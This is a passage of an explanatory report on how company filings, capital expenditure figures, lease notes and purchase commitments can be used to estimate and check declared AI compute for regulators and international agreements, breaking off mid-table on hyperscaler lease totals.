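# Corporate Disclosures as Evidence of AI Compute Buildout

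## Declared AI compute and the company records that could check it

AI compute is the computing capacity on which companies train and run AI models. It consists of specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia, housed by the thousand in data centres that supply power and cooling. Governments and researchers want to measure compute because, unlike data or algorithms, it is hard to copy and hard to hide. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists, adds that developers of advanced models need compute, and that one manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

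No public register lists those chips. Outsiders estimate the total from company announcements and from corporate disclosures, which are the annual reports, lease notes, bond documents and tax filings that companies produce for investors, lenders and governments. Companies write these disclosures in dollars and for other purposes, so outsiders have to convert the figures into chips or megawatts. But outsiders can read them without anyone's permission, and auditors check part of them. The disclosures are most useful for testing declared compute, the AI computing capacity that a company or state reports to the public, a regulator or a treaty body.

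### What a declaration would contain

A full declaration would list each site's location and electrical power, the number of chips of each model, the company that owns the hardware and the company that uses it. Proposals for international agreements on AI already include most of these items. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a register in which owners report their chips and the chips' locations to a central regulator and update the entry at every sale. They also propose a register of data centres, which might cover sites of 1 MW and above. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate declarations of ownership from declarations of use. They consider ownership less sensitive, since a declaration of use would include model weights and training code, and they point out that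 the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns, however, that location and capacity alone could reveal strategically sensitive information.

A chip count alone is a poor measure of compute because chip models differ widely in speed, so analysts convert counts to H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the chip that dominated the AI build-out of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, sets the unit at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the H100's rated maximum. Amazon's Trainium2 is rated at 1,299 trillion, or 0.66 H100e. These ratings leave out memory, networking and the share of the rated speed that real software reaches.

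Power gives another route to the same quantity. IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment alone draws; facility power adds cooling and electrical losses. For an H100, Epoch AI starts from 1,275 watts of server power per chip, adds about 14% for the rest of the IT equipment and arrives at 1,453 watts. Suppose, then, that a company declares 100 MW of IT power. If the site holds only H100s, dividing 100 million watts by 1,453 gives about 68,800 chips. The result changes a good deal with other hardware:

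| Chip | H100e per chip | IT power per chip | Chips in 100 MW | H100e in 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 1,453 W | 68,800 | 68,800 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 | 871 W | 114,800 | 75,400 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2.53 | 2,090 W | 47,800 | 121,000 |

The same 100 MW provides about 1.8 times as much computing capacity with GB200s, a later Nvidia generation, as with H100s. A declaration that gives megawatts but not the chip mix therefore leaves computing capacity uncertain by nearly a factor of two. The uncertainty grows if the company meant facility power, because Epoch AI allows a ratio of facility to IT power between 1.1 and 1.7, which would leave between 59 and 91 MW for the computers. Published conversions disagree even for a single chip model. Scher and Thiergart, working from Nvidia's server datasheet, put 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, whereas Epoch AI's figure implies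 145 MW.

Declaring both chips and power lets an inspector check each figure against the other. In what Scher and Thiergart call power accounting, the inspector compares the power the declared chips should draw with the power the site actually draws. A higher actual draw points to undeclared chips. Scher and Thiergart concede that the comparison is difficult where a building mixes old and new chips, or AI servers with ordinary ones.

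### What companies and states declare now

OpenAI has made the fullest voluntary statement about its compute. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), Friar, its chief financial officer, put the company's compute at 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), no other leading AI developer has disclosed its capacity over time in units of power.

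Friar names no sites, chips or owners, and does not specify whether the figures are for the end of each year or whether they mean IT power or facility power. Epoch AI treats them as year-end figures and puts a 90% probability on their meaning IT power, partly because technology companies usually quote IT power and partly because OpenAI would have surprisingly few chips if the figures meant facility power. A separate estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending is close to the IT power reading. If the figures mean facility power, 1.9 GW would correspond to between 1.1 and 1.7 GW of IT power.

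The statement's purpose also affects how to check it. Friar compared the compute figures with revenue, which had grown about as fast, and argued that more compute would have brought in more customers. A company making this case to investors gains from a large figure, while a company or state reporting to a treaty body that caps compute would gain from a small one. A reviewer should therefore look first for exaggeration in voluntary figures and for omissions in treaty declarations.

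Other companies have published chip counts, but each covers one chip model at one point in time rather than the company's whole fleet. Meta announced the acquisition of 350,000 H100s. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, cites that announcement as a source of data for a map of large clusters. Amazon disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026.

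Legal duties to declare compute mostly concern training runs, which are a poor guide to a company's computing capacity. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. Erben and colleagues explain that the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model meets or will meet this threshold. Every provider of a general-purpose model must also keep documentation of the computing resources, training time and energy consumption involved, and hand it over on request. These duties have applied since August 2025. The declarations do not establish how much hardware a provider has, because 10,000 chips running for 100 days perform as many operations as 100,000 chips running for ten.

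Few laws require companies to report their computing hardware. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to report the existence and location of any computing cluster above 10^20 operations per second. Counted in 8-bit operations, that is about 50,500 H100s, or 73 MW of IT power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in 2026, requires developers above a training threshold of 10^26 operations to publish safety information, but not their chip holdings. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 comes closer. It requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of IT power, roughly 340 H100s, to report energy data each year, but it covers data centres of every kind and does not require a count of AI chips.

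The public record is sparser for China. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists China, the EU and the US as places where developers must document and report on their systems. It cites the generative AI rules that Beijing issued in July 2023, which apply to services that companies offer to the public. The Board cites no Chinese requirement to declare chips or data centres.

### Correctness and completeness

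A declaration can be incorrect or incomplete, and each failure needs its own test. Suppose a company declares 50,000 GB200 chips at one site, where they should draw about 105 MW of IT power. Testing correctness means checking whether the site holds those chips. Testing completeness means checking whether the company has chips anywhere else, since it could pass the correctness test at every site on its list and still run an unlisted fleet.

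Baker and colleagues require declarations to be "correct and complete", where complete means that nothing is omitted. They divide the search for omissions into two tasks: accounting for how known data centres use their chips, and ruling out hidden clusters, whether in a closed-off part of a known building or at a separate site. Company accounts can contribute almost nothing to the first task, since they do not record which programs ran on which machines, but they are more relevant to the second. Baker and colleagues also reason that a violator will choose the least guarded route, so a regime's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest check. If so, making tests of correctness more precise adds little security while the checks on completeness remain weak.

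Erben and colleagues make the same distinction for training runs, between providers that under-report and providers that do not report at all. To detect under-reporting, they suggest comparing estimates based on different data, such as hardware hours, model size and energy consumption. They note that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and they would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. But the provider supplies most of the inputs, so a consistent set of false figures could pass this check.

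Financial records help check declared AI compute because companies prepare them for other readers, and because consolidated accounts cover every subsidiary that the parent controls. If a company spends far more on servers than its declared sites could have cost, either the declaration omits something or the money went on other equipment. Accounts therefore offer some test of whether a declaration is complete within one company, provided that company publishes them.

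The best-known verification proposals cover financial evidence very briefly. Baker and colleagues base their scheme on six main layers, including security features in chips, sensors in data centres and whistleblower programmes, and list 15 supplementary mechanisms. Financial audits are among the 15 and get two sentences, which say that a verifier could check whether an organisation's cash flows add up, and that forgery would be possible but harder where whistleblowers exist. Open-source information gets three sentences. Baker and colleagues call these mechanisms supplementary because each is too narrow to settle any part of the problem or too easy to evade, though they add that trying to evade one may expose the violator to another.

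*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes financial intelligence among its ten methods and covers it in two sentences and a precedent. The method concerns payments. Banks would flag unusual purchases of AI hardware, and governments would compare the results with customs data. The precedent comes from US anti-money-laundering rules, under which a bank's report of suspicious activity once led investigators to an international bribery scheme and more than $100 million in criminal proceeds. Scher and Thiergart also give the subject two sentences, on the money trail that a covert project might leave when it buys chips and components.

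None of these entries considers the accounts that companies already publish. The omission makes sense for the opponent these researchers have in mind, a well-resourced state determined to deceive, because a published balance sheet is weak evidence against such a state. It makes less sense when the declaring party is a listed company with auditors, lenders and shareholders, and such companies own much of the world's AI hardware.

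### The filings and who makes them

In the United States, companies file their reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them online. The annual report, Form 10-K, contains a year's financial statements and the notes that explain them, and an independent auditor must give an opinion on both. The notes hold much of the useful detail, including lease commitments, purchase obligations and contracted revenue. The quarterly report, Form 10-Q, updates the figures after a lighter review by the auditor. Companies also file Form 8-K, normally within four business days, when certain events occur, such as taking on a large debt or signing a major contract outside their ordinary business. Deciding whether a contract is outside the ordinary business takes some judgement, so a large order for computing capacity may not produce a filing.

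A company that wants to sell securities to the public must first file a registration statement, usually Form S-1 for a newcomer. It includes audited accounts for past years, a description of the business and its risks, and often the main contracts as exhibits. If the company was previously private, the filing can make several years of its records public at once.

Executives also speak to analysts on earnings calls each quarter. Rules against fraud apply to these remarks, but no auditor examines them. The same is true of much of the text in an annual report, including most descriptions of data centres. The audited figures are in dollars, and estimating compute from them usually takes more conversion than starting from chip counts or gigawatts, which tend to appear in the unaudited text, in press releases or on calls.

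Companies must report if they have securities listed on a US exchange, have sold securities through a registration statement, or have more than $10 million in assets and a large number of shareholders, generally 2,000. Legal exemptions free many large private companies from this duty. OpenAI was one of them when Friar published its power figures, so it had no audited public accounts to check them against.

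### Owners, renters and users

An AI chip's owner, renter and user may be three different companies. For example, a neocloud, a newer company that mainly rents out AI chips, might buy a cluster and lease it to Microsoft, which might run OpenAI's models on it. The neocloud would record the cluster as an asset, and Microsoft would report a lease or a purchase commitment. OpenAI would have at most a bill for cloud services, which it need not publish while it is private.

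Most public estimates start with the companies that own the chips, or further up the supply chain. Epoch AI estimates how many chips were sold mainly from the revenue that chip vendors report, along with price estimates from analysts and the press. It then assigns the chips to buyers using vendors' disclosures and earnings commentary. The result, *AI Chip Owners*, covers only ownership, and most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. Cloud companies own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

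Google and Meta pose the opposite problem because each owns a vast fleet and uses only part of it for its advanced AI laboratory. The rest runs advertising, other products or, in Google's case, outside customers' work. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 therefore has a wider range, from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100e, than its estimate for OpenAI, from 1.25 to 2.2 million.

Two developers could both report their compute use honestly but define it differently. Microsoft has run OpenAI's models for its own customers on its own machines, and this capacity may equal up to roughly a quarter of OpenAI's direct fleet. Epoch AI thinks the 1.9 GW figure probably excludes it. By contrast, when Amazon or Google sells access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic pays for the computing and books all the revenue.

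Mixing the categories also leads to double counting. Epoch AI estimates that about 700,000 Trainium2 chips were at an Amazon campus in Indiana built for Anthropic at the end of 2025. If Amazon declared them as owner and Anthropic declared them as user, a regulator who added the two declarations would count every chip twice. Declarations need a separate column for each role, and a regulator can use an accounting record to check only the column for the role it documents.

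A filing occasionally links a chip maker to an AI developer at the other end of the supply chain. In its annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, Nvidia wrote that "one AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI concludes that this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in the same words. Companies often use 10% of revenue as the threshold for naming a large customer, but it is unclear from Nvidia's wording whether this company's share was that high.

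## Capital expenditure and how many chips it buys

Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends on assets it will use for more than a year, such as land, buildings, servers and chips. Of the accounting records that bear on AI compute, capex is the closest to an actual purchase of hardware. The hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) report it every quarter. It largely leaves out companies that rent chips, such as OpenAI, because the chips' owners record the spending.

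Hyperscalers do not disclose how much of their capex goes to AI or to chips. Outsiders have to estimate both shares, after first working out what each company counts as capex.

### What each company counts

In US accounts, the starting point is the cash flow statement line usually called purchases of property and equipment, which records the cash a company paid in the period. Accounting rules do not define capex, so the total that executives quote may differ, mostly because of leases. A lease that gives the tenant most of an asset's value is a finance lease, which the tenant records much like a purchase with borrowed money. Any other lease is an operating lease, which works like ordinary rent.

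Meta counts cash purchases and the principal it repays on finance leases as capex. For the first quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) reported capex of $19.84 billion, with $19.00 billion in purchases and $0.84 billion in principal. Microsoft counts the whole value of a finance lease when the lease begins. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported quarterly capex of $41 billion, including $5.6 billion of finance leases, mainly for large data-centre sites. If each company took on a $5 billion building under a finance lease, Microsoft's capex would rise by $5 billion in the quarter the lease began, while Meta's would rise by a small fraction of that each year until the lease ended.

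A company can also change what it counts as capex. From July 2026 Microsoft extended the estimated life of its data centres from 15 to 25 years. US accountants commonly treat a lease as a finance lease if it covers at least three quarters of the asset's remaining life. A 15-year lease used to cover the whole life of a new building, but it now covers 60%, so it becomes an operating lease, which Microsoft's capex excludes. The company's capex forecast for calendar 2026 fell from $190 billion to $175 billion as a result, according to CNA's *Microsoft says cash will keep flowing from AI, shares rise* (2026), although its spending plans had not changed.

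Amazon excludes finance leases from its capital expenditure, and Amazon (2026) also subtracts proceeds from sales and incentives from its purchases. These deductions probably explain why reported figures for its third quarter of 2026 differ. CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026) gives $77.26 billion, while *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of the earnings call, gives $75.9 billion. A bigger complication is that the spending covers more than chips. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) notes that Amazon's forecast of $220 billion for 2026 includes robots, semiconductors and satellites. Epoch AI adds that a large minority of the company's spending goes on warehouses and other retail infrastructure.

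Alphabet, Google's parent company, designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and began selling them to other companies in 2026. IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026) reports that Alphabet has been building up inventory for these sales. Because these chips are goods for sale, they count as working capital and Alphabet's capex doesn't include them. They should appear in the capex of whichever company buys them.

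Oracle reports capex both before and after subtracting customers' prepayments. *甲骨文电话会* (龙, 2026), which reproduces Oracle's September 2026 earnings call in Chinese, gives capex for the quarter to August as $28 billion, or $18 billion net of prepayments. The larger figure is better for counting hardware because Oracle buys the equipment even when customers advance the cash. But neither figure includes the chips that some customers now supply themselves for use in Oracle's data centres.

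Oracle also spends unusually little on property. Epoch AI quotes Oracle's management as saying that the "vast majority" of its capex is for revenue-generating equipment, because Oracle leases its land, buildings and power. A dollar of Oracle's capex therefore probably buys more chips than a dollar of Meta's.

The figures for Meta's latest quarter come from *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026), and those for Microsoft's come from CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. Epoch AI gives 2025 totals for every hyperscaler except Amazon, whose figure D'Innocenzio reports.

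| Company | Latest quarter | 2025 | Forecast for 2026 | What the total counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.9 billion | $128 billion | About $220 billion | Cash purchases, less sale proceeds and incentives |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | About $90 billion | $195–205 billion | Cash purchases |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | About $110 billion | About $170 billion | Purchases plus new finance leases |
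| Meta | $34.9 billion | $72 billion | $135–145 billion | Cash purchases plus principal on finance leases |
| Oracle | $28 billion (to August) | About $35 billion (year to November) | $90–95 billion (year to May 2027) | Purchases, before customer prepayments |

The forecasts add up to roughly $820 billion, using the midpoint of each range. Gerut cites an S&P Global analyst's total of $790 billion for technology infrastructure in 2026, and CNA puts Big Tech's spending at more than $700 billion. These totals cover different companies and periods, so they can differ by around $100 billion even before anyone estimates how many chips the money buys.

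### From dollars to chips

The conversion from capex to computing capacity is a chain of multiplications and one division:

H100e = capex × AI share × hardware share ÷ price per chip × H100e per chip

The AI share is the part of capex spent on AI data centres. The hardware share is the part of that money spent on chips and the servers and networks around them, rather than on land, buildings and power supply. Dividing by the price gives the number of chips, and the last factor converts that number to H100e. Meta's $72 billion for 2025 is a good example because Meta relies mainly on Nvidia and has no warehouse network like Amazon's.

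Meta does not disclose what share of its capex goes to AI, but the growth of its industry's capex allows a rough estimate. Epoch AI finds that the hyperscalers other than Oracle spend three to four times as much on capex as they did before ChatGPT. If non-AI spending had stayed flat, AI's share would be between 67% and 75%. The share would be lower if non-AI spending grew, and higher if AI displaced some of it. A range of 60% to 80% allows for both possibilities.

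The best evidence for the hardware share comes from Microsoft, which splits its capex into long-lived assets, such as buildings, and short-lived ones. The short-lived assets are mostly general-purpose processors (CPUs) and graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI. Short-lived assets made up about half of Microsoft's capex in the third quarter of 2025, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that analyses the company, and roughly two thirds by the second quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft. Applying this range of 50% to 67% to Meta assumes that Meta divides its capex similarly.

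Prices vary with the generation of chip and what the price includes. Epoch AI estimates $30,000 to $40,000 or more per GPU for the chips that CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, was installing in 2025. It puts complete GB200 racks, including networking, at under $50,000 per GPU. The example therefore uses $30,000 to $50,000 per GPU.

Hyperscalers also get discounts on Nvidia servers, paying 5% to 10% less than neoclouds according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. If hyperscalers make up a share *h* of the market and receive a discount *d*, Epoch AI shows that each of their dollars buys (1 − *hd*) ÷ (1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average price implies. If they make up half the market, a 5% to 10% discount gets them 3% to 6% more chips. This difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

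The last step depends on the mix of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the GPUs CoreWeave added in 2025 averaged a little over 2.1 H100e each. A purchase of only GB200s would average 2.53. Meta may have bought some slower chips too, so the example uses 2.0 to 2.5 H100e per chip.

| Step | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total capex | $72 billion | $72 billion | 1.0 |
| Spent on AI (60–80%) | $43.2 billion | $57.6 billion | 1.3 |
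| Spent on AI hardware (50–67%) | $21.6 billion | $38.4 billion | 1.8 |
| Chips (at $50,000 or $30,000 each) | 432,000 | 1,280,000 | 3.0 |
| H100e (2.0–2.5 per chip) | 864,000 | 3,200,000 | 3.7 |

Each assumption varies by at most a factor of 1.7, but together they produce a final range that spans a factor of 3.7. Price contributes the most to that range, and it would also be the easiest assumption for a reviewer to narrow, with a few invoices or a vendor's cooperation.

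The ends of the range are extreme, because they require every assumption to err in the same direction. Epoch AI handles this in its own estimates with Monte Carlo sampling, in which a computer draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. A simpler calculation gives a similar result here. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and independent errors then combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If each range in the example is a 90% interval and the errors are independent, the 90% interval for the result runs from about 1.2 to 2.3 million H100e, a factor of two. GB200s with that capacity would draw 1.0 to 1.9 GW of IT power.

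The errors are not entirely independent, because newer chips both cost more and compute faster. Meta is therefore unlikely to have paid $30,000 for chips worth 2.5 H100e each, and the true range is probably a little narrower still. A declaration that Meta bought only 500,000 H100e in 2025 would fall far below the range and need an explanation. Declarations of 1.4 million and 2.1 million would both fall within it, though the second is 50% larger.

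### Capex as a test of Nvidia's customer list

Epoch AI also makes the comparison starting from Nvidia's sales. Analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated how much of Nvidia's revenue comes from each large customer. Averaging their estimates for 2024, Epoch AI attributes 19% to Microsoft and 9.5% to Meta. Data-centre products made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue, and hyperscalers presumably buy few of its gaming products, so Microsoft's and Meta's shares of data-centre sales are roughly 21% and 11%.

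Multiplying those shares by Nvidia's data-centre revenue gives each company's implied spending with Nvidia, and dividing that by the company's reported capex shows whether the estimate is plausible. Implied spending close to the whole of capex would be impossible, and a move in the wrong direction would be suspicious. The ratio rose quickly through 2023 for both Microsoft and Meta and reached about 30% in 2024, as one would expect if AI was taking a growing share of their budgets.

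The test led Epoch AI to change its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%. With the share held at 11%, the ratio fell in 2025, even though Meta's capex was growing fast that year, presumably because of AI. With a share of 13% to 14%, the ratio rose slightly. Epoch AI left Microsoft's share at 21%.

This is modest evidence for a change of two percentage points. Nvidia's share of Meta's budget could actually have fallen, for instance if Meta spent heavily on land and buildings before buying chips, or bought more from Nvidia's rivals. Meta is one of the two largest customers for AI chips from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor, and has installed hundreds of thousands of chips of its own design. When Epoch AI tried to estimate Nvidia purchases directly from capex, it got about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft, both below the shares it adopted. It considers all these figures compatible and has left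 a full model for later. Meta's stated purchasing plan for 2024 would have given it about 12.5% of that year's sales of Nvidia's then-current generation, but Meta never confirmed that it carried out the plan.

Capex can therefore show that an estimate is about the right size, but not whether 11% or 13% is correct. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion. Two percentage points of that is $4 billion, which would buy 80,000 to 130,000 chips at the prices above, enough for a large cluster.

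A reviewer can also count the same evidence twice. Thirteen per cent of $200 billion is $26 billion, which falls within the $21.6–38.4 billion that the worked example gives for Meta's AI hardware. This agreement is not independent confirmation, because Epoch AI chose 13% partly on the basis of Meta's capex. The same is true of Oracle, whose share Epoch AI estimates largely from its capex. Oracle spends about half as much as Meta, which would suggest about 6% of Nvidia's data-centre sales, but Epoch AI raises this to 7–8% because so much of Oracle's spending goes on equipment.

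The test is much weaker for Google and Amazon, which use their own chips as well as Nvidia's. Google's capex in 2025 was about $18 billion higher than Meta's. It spent $12–13 billion on TPUs alone, and Epoch AI thinks that servers, buildings and other costs brought its total TPU-related spending to several times that amount. Google could therefore have bought less from Nvidia than Meta did, as analysts believe, while spending more overall, but how much less can't be worked out from these figures. Amazon's capex is hard to interpret for the same reason, since it includes Trainium chips, and it also covers warehouses. For both companies, Epoch AI relies more on press reports of large orders and on what Nvidia discloses about its biggest customers, and it gives each a share of about 9%.

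Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2026 that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, as D'Innocenzio reports. Over a 92-day quarter, that comes to about 570,000 chips. They would provide about 375,000 H100e if all were Trainium2s, or about 1.4 million if all were GB200s. The quarter's capex was roughly $133,000 per installed chip, well over twice the price of a GB200 with its networking. The rest of the money must have gone on buildings, Amazon's other businesses and chips it had not yet installed, but nobody outside the company can work out the proportions.

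Capex is more useful for ruling out a reported figure. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200s for a data-centre campus in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI. Epoch AI points out that this works out to $100,000 per chip, about double the usual price. Oracle's entire capex for the four quarters to November 2025 was about $35 billion, too little to cover that purchase. The reported sum may include a later expansion or equipment other than computers.

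### Prices, delays and forecasts

Capex can rise without any increase in computing capacity. In April 2026 Meta raised its capex forecast for the year from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion. It attributed the increase mainly to higher component prices and, to a lesser extent, to extra data-centre costs for capacity in future years. Neither would add chips in 2026, but an analyst who applied the worked example's assumptions to the additional $10 billion would estimate 60,000 to 178,000 new chips.

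Other companies faced the same price rises. Microsoft included higher component prices in its $41 billion for the second quarter, and Asianet Newsable's *AMZN Stock Drops 7% As AI Spending Soars Past Expectations* (2026) attributes the increase in Amazon's forecast to a shortage of memory chips. Applying 2025 prices to 2026 capex therefore overestimates the number of chips bought. If hardware prices rose by 20%, the same money would buy 17% fewer chips.

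A higher forecast may also mean that hardware is arriving faster. Alphabet raised its forecast in July 2026 from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion. Its chief financial officer told analysts that faster-than-expected delivery of capacity contributed to the increase, according to Investor.bg's *Целта на Alphabet за разходи за 205 млрд. долара подхрани опасенията* (2026), a Bulgarian version of a Reuters report. Meta and Alphabet thus raised their forecasts by similar amounts, but their explanations, which no auditor checked, have opposite implications for compute.

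Capex also includes chips that a company owns but has not yet installed and powered, a stage that can last weeks or months. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in October 2025 that the company had for several years been short of space or power for its processors, not of the processors themselves, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*.

Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave took about three months to bring new chips into service in early 2025 and about five weeks by the end of that year. Even then, it owned about 852,000 H100e but was operating about 781,000. Microsoft says that in its largest regions, it nearly halved the time between a GPU's arrival and first use over the year to June 2026. The delay therefore varies by company and over time.

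The delay matters more when spending is growing quickly. Meta's capex was $19.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $31 billion in the second and $34.9 billion in the third. If Meta declared the chips it had brought into operation during the third quarter, a reviewer who compared the declaration with third-quarter capex would expect 13% more chips than one who used second-quarter capex, and 76% more than one who used first-quarter capex. Comparing totals over a year or longer is better because it makes the choice of quarter less important.

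Oracle's disclosures allow a rare comparison of the conversion with a chip count. Oracle (2026) reported that it had delivered more than 300,000 GPUs and 850 MW of data-centre capacity to customers since the end of May. Its capex for the quarter was $28 billion. If 90% of that went on equipment at $50,000 per GPU, Oracle would have bought about 500,000 GPUs, two thirds more than the number it reported. Oracle probably spent some of the money on chips it had not yet delivered and some on ordinary servers and storage, and prices had also risen since 2025. Any chips that customers supplied themselves would make the discrepancy larger, because they are in the delivery count but not in the capex.

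Companies also often miss their capex forecasts. Microsoft forecast more than $50 billion for the quarter to September 2026 and recorded $45.2 billion. CNA reports that an investor relations executive blamed late deliveries of capacity from third parties and said the company's underlying plans had not changed. Those deliveries were probably leased data centres, which Microsoft adds to capex when the lease begins. At the same time, Microsoft lowered its forecast for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion. The forecast had fallen by $20 billion since the spring, first because of an accounting change and then because of a delay. Neither reduction shows that Microsoft had decided to buy fewer chips.

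Meta's forecast for 2026 also depends heavily on fourth-quarter spending. Meta spent about $86 billion in the first nine months, so it would need to spend $49–59 billion in the fourth quarter to reach its range of $135–145 billion, at least 41% more than in the third. If Meta declared in October how much compute it expected to own in December, a reviewer could check the declaration only against spending that had not yet happened. The audited figure comes with the annual report, and Meta filed its 2025 report on 29 January 2026.

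## Leases and purchase commitments not yet on the balance sheet

Capex mostly records what a company has already bought. Capacity for later years shows up first in contracts to rent data centres that landlords are still building and in orders for servers, chips and cloud services. These contracts usually add nothing to the buyer's balance sheet when they are signed, but the company describes them in the notes to its accounts. The hyperscalers' notes now cover well over $2 trillion of future payments.

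### How the accounts treat each obligation

Topic 842, the lease standard in US generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), requires a tenant to record almost every lease longer than a year, whether operating or finance, as an asset and a matching liability. The liability is the present value of the remaining rent, with each payment discounted for the time until it is due.

A tenant records a lease on its balance sheet when the lease commences, which is the day the landlord hands over the asset. In an example from *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026), a lease signed in 2026 for a hall that opens in 2029 commences in 2029. Before commencement, Topic 842 requires only a description in the notes, and only if the lease creates significant rights and obligations. Companies usually give the undiscounted total of future payments and a range of start dates.

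A non-cancelable purchase commitment is a contract to buy goods or services that the buyer cannot drop without paying. Topic 440 requires companies to disclose some long-term commitments of this kind, mainly those that helped a supplier finance its facilities. The SEC also requires companies to discuss their material cash needs. Under these rules, companies have some freedom over which commitments they include in a published total.

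| Obligation | Where it appears | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Operating lease, commenced | Balance sheet, with a payment schedule in the leases note | Topic 842 |
| Finance lease, commenced | Balance sheet, often within property and equipment, with a payment schedule in the leases note | Topic 842 |
| Lease not yet commenced | Leases note or commitments note only | Topic 842 |
| Non-cancelable purchase commitment | Commitments note, and often management's discussion of cash needs | Topic 440 and SEC rules |

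A contract for computing can be a lease or a purchase commitment. It is a lease if the customer controls an identified asset, such as a particular cluster, for an agreed period. If the customer buys the same amount of computing as a service and the provider chooses the machines, it is a purchase commitment. A reviewer looking for rented chips therefore has to read both totals.

### Meta's notes in 2026

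Meta publishes both totals in its commitments note. The March figures below come from its first-quarter 10-Q, and the June figures come from its second-quarter 10-Q, as given in Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet*. The September commitments come from the third-quarter 10-Q, as given in Rijo's *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (2026). Sean reports that the leases grew by 27.5% in the third quarter, which puts them at about $355.7 billion.

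| Date | Leases not yet commenced | Other non-cancelable commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2026 | $182.88 billion | $237.67 billion |
| 30 June 2026 | $278.99 billion | $349.31 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | About $355.7 billion | $454.52 billion |

The lease total was $58.14 billion a year before the last of these dates, according to the financial data site OpenCapital, so it grew about sixfold in twelve months. All three 2026 figures are unaudited because they come from quarterly reports.

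Each total rises when Meta signs a contract and falls when a lease commences or Meta pays for a delivery. In July 2026 Meta signed data-centre leases worth about $68 billion and disclosed them in its June-quarter report, which it had not yet filed. The lease total rose by about $77 billion between June and September. The remaining $9 billion is the value of other leases Meta signed minus the value of leases that commenced, and outsiders cannot separate the two. The total can therefore rise only slightly even when a large amount of capacity comes into use.

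*The huge lurking leverage of AI hyperscalers*, an October opinion piece in The Business Times, puts Meta's leases at about $347 billion. This figure is higher than the June total because it adds the July leases.

Meta's description of the leases has changed too. In March it covered data centres, colocations (space in data centres that a tenant shares with other companies) and certain network infrastructure. Sean's list from the latest note also includes energy-related infrastructure, so some of the growth since March may be for power equipment rather than more data halls.

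The other commitments relate more directly to computing hardware. In March Meta described them as mostly cloud capacity from other companies and investments in servers, network infrastructure and data centres, along with consumer hardware for Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division. Only $89.9 billion of the $237.67 billion was due by the end of 2027. Meta was also obliged to buy up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity over five years, an amount that would shrink if the provider sold that capacity to someone else. Meta reported this obligation separately because it might never have to pay the full amount.

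Servers will count as capex when Meta buys them, so adding these commitments to a capex forecast would count some hardware twice. Payments for cloud services are operating expenses and will never appear in Meta's capex. The cloud provider records the same contract as future revenue. If Meta declared all the compute it uses, cloud contracts could account for a large difference between that total and its own hardware purchases, but Meta does not publish how much of the $454.52 billion they represent.

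### Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Alphabet

Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026) compared the five companies' filings in August and found about $1.09 trillion of leases that had not commenced, nearly four times the $285 billion of lease liabilities already on their balance sheets.

| Company | Leases not yet commenced, mid-2026 | What the total covers |
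|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $329.1 billion | Primarily data centres; some contracts still conditional |
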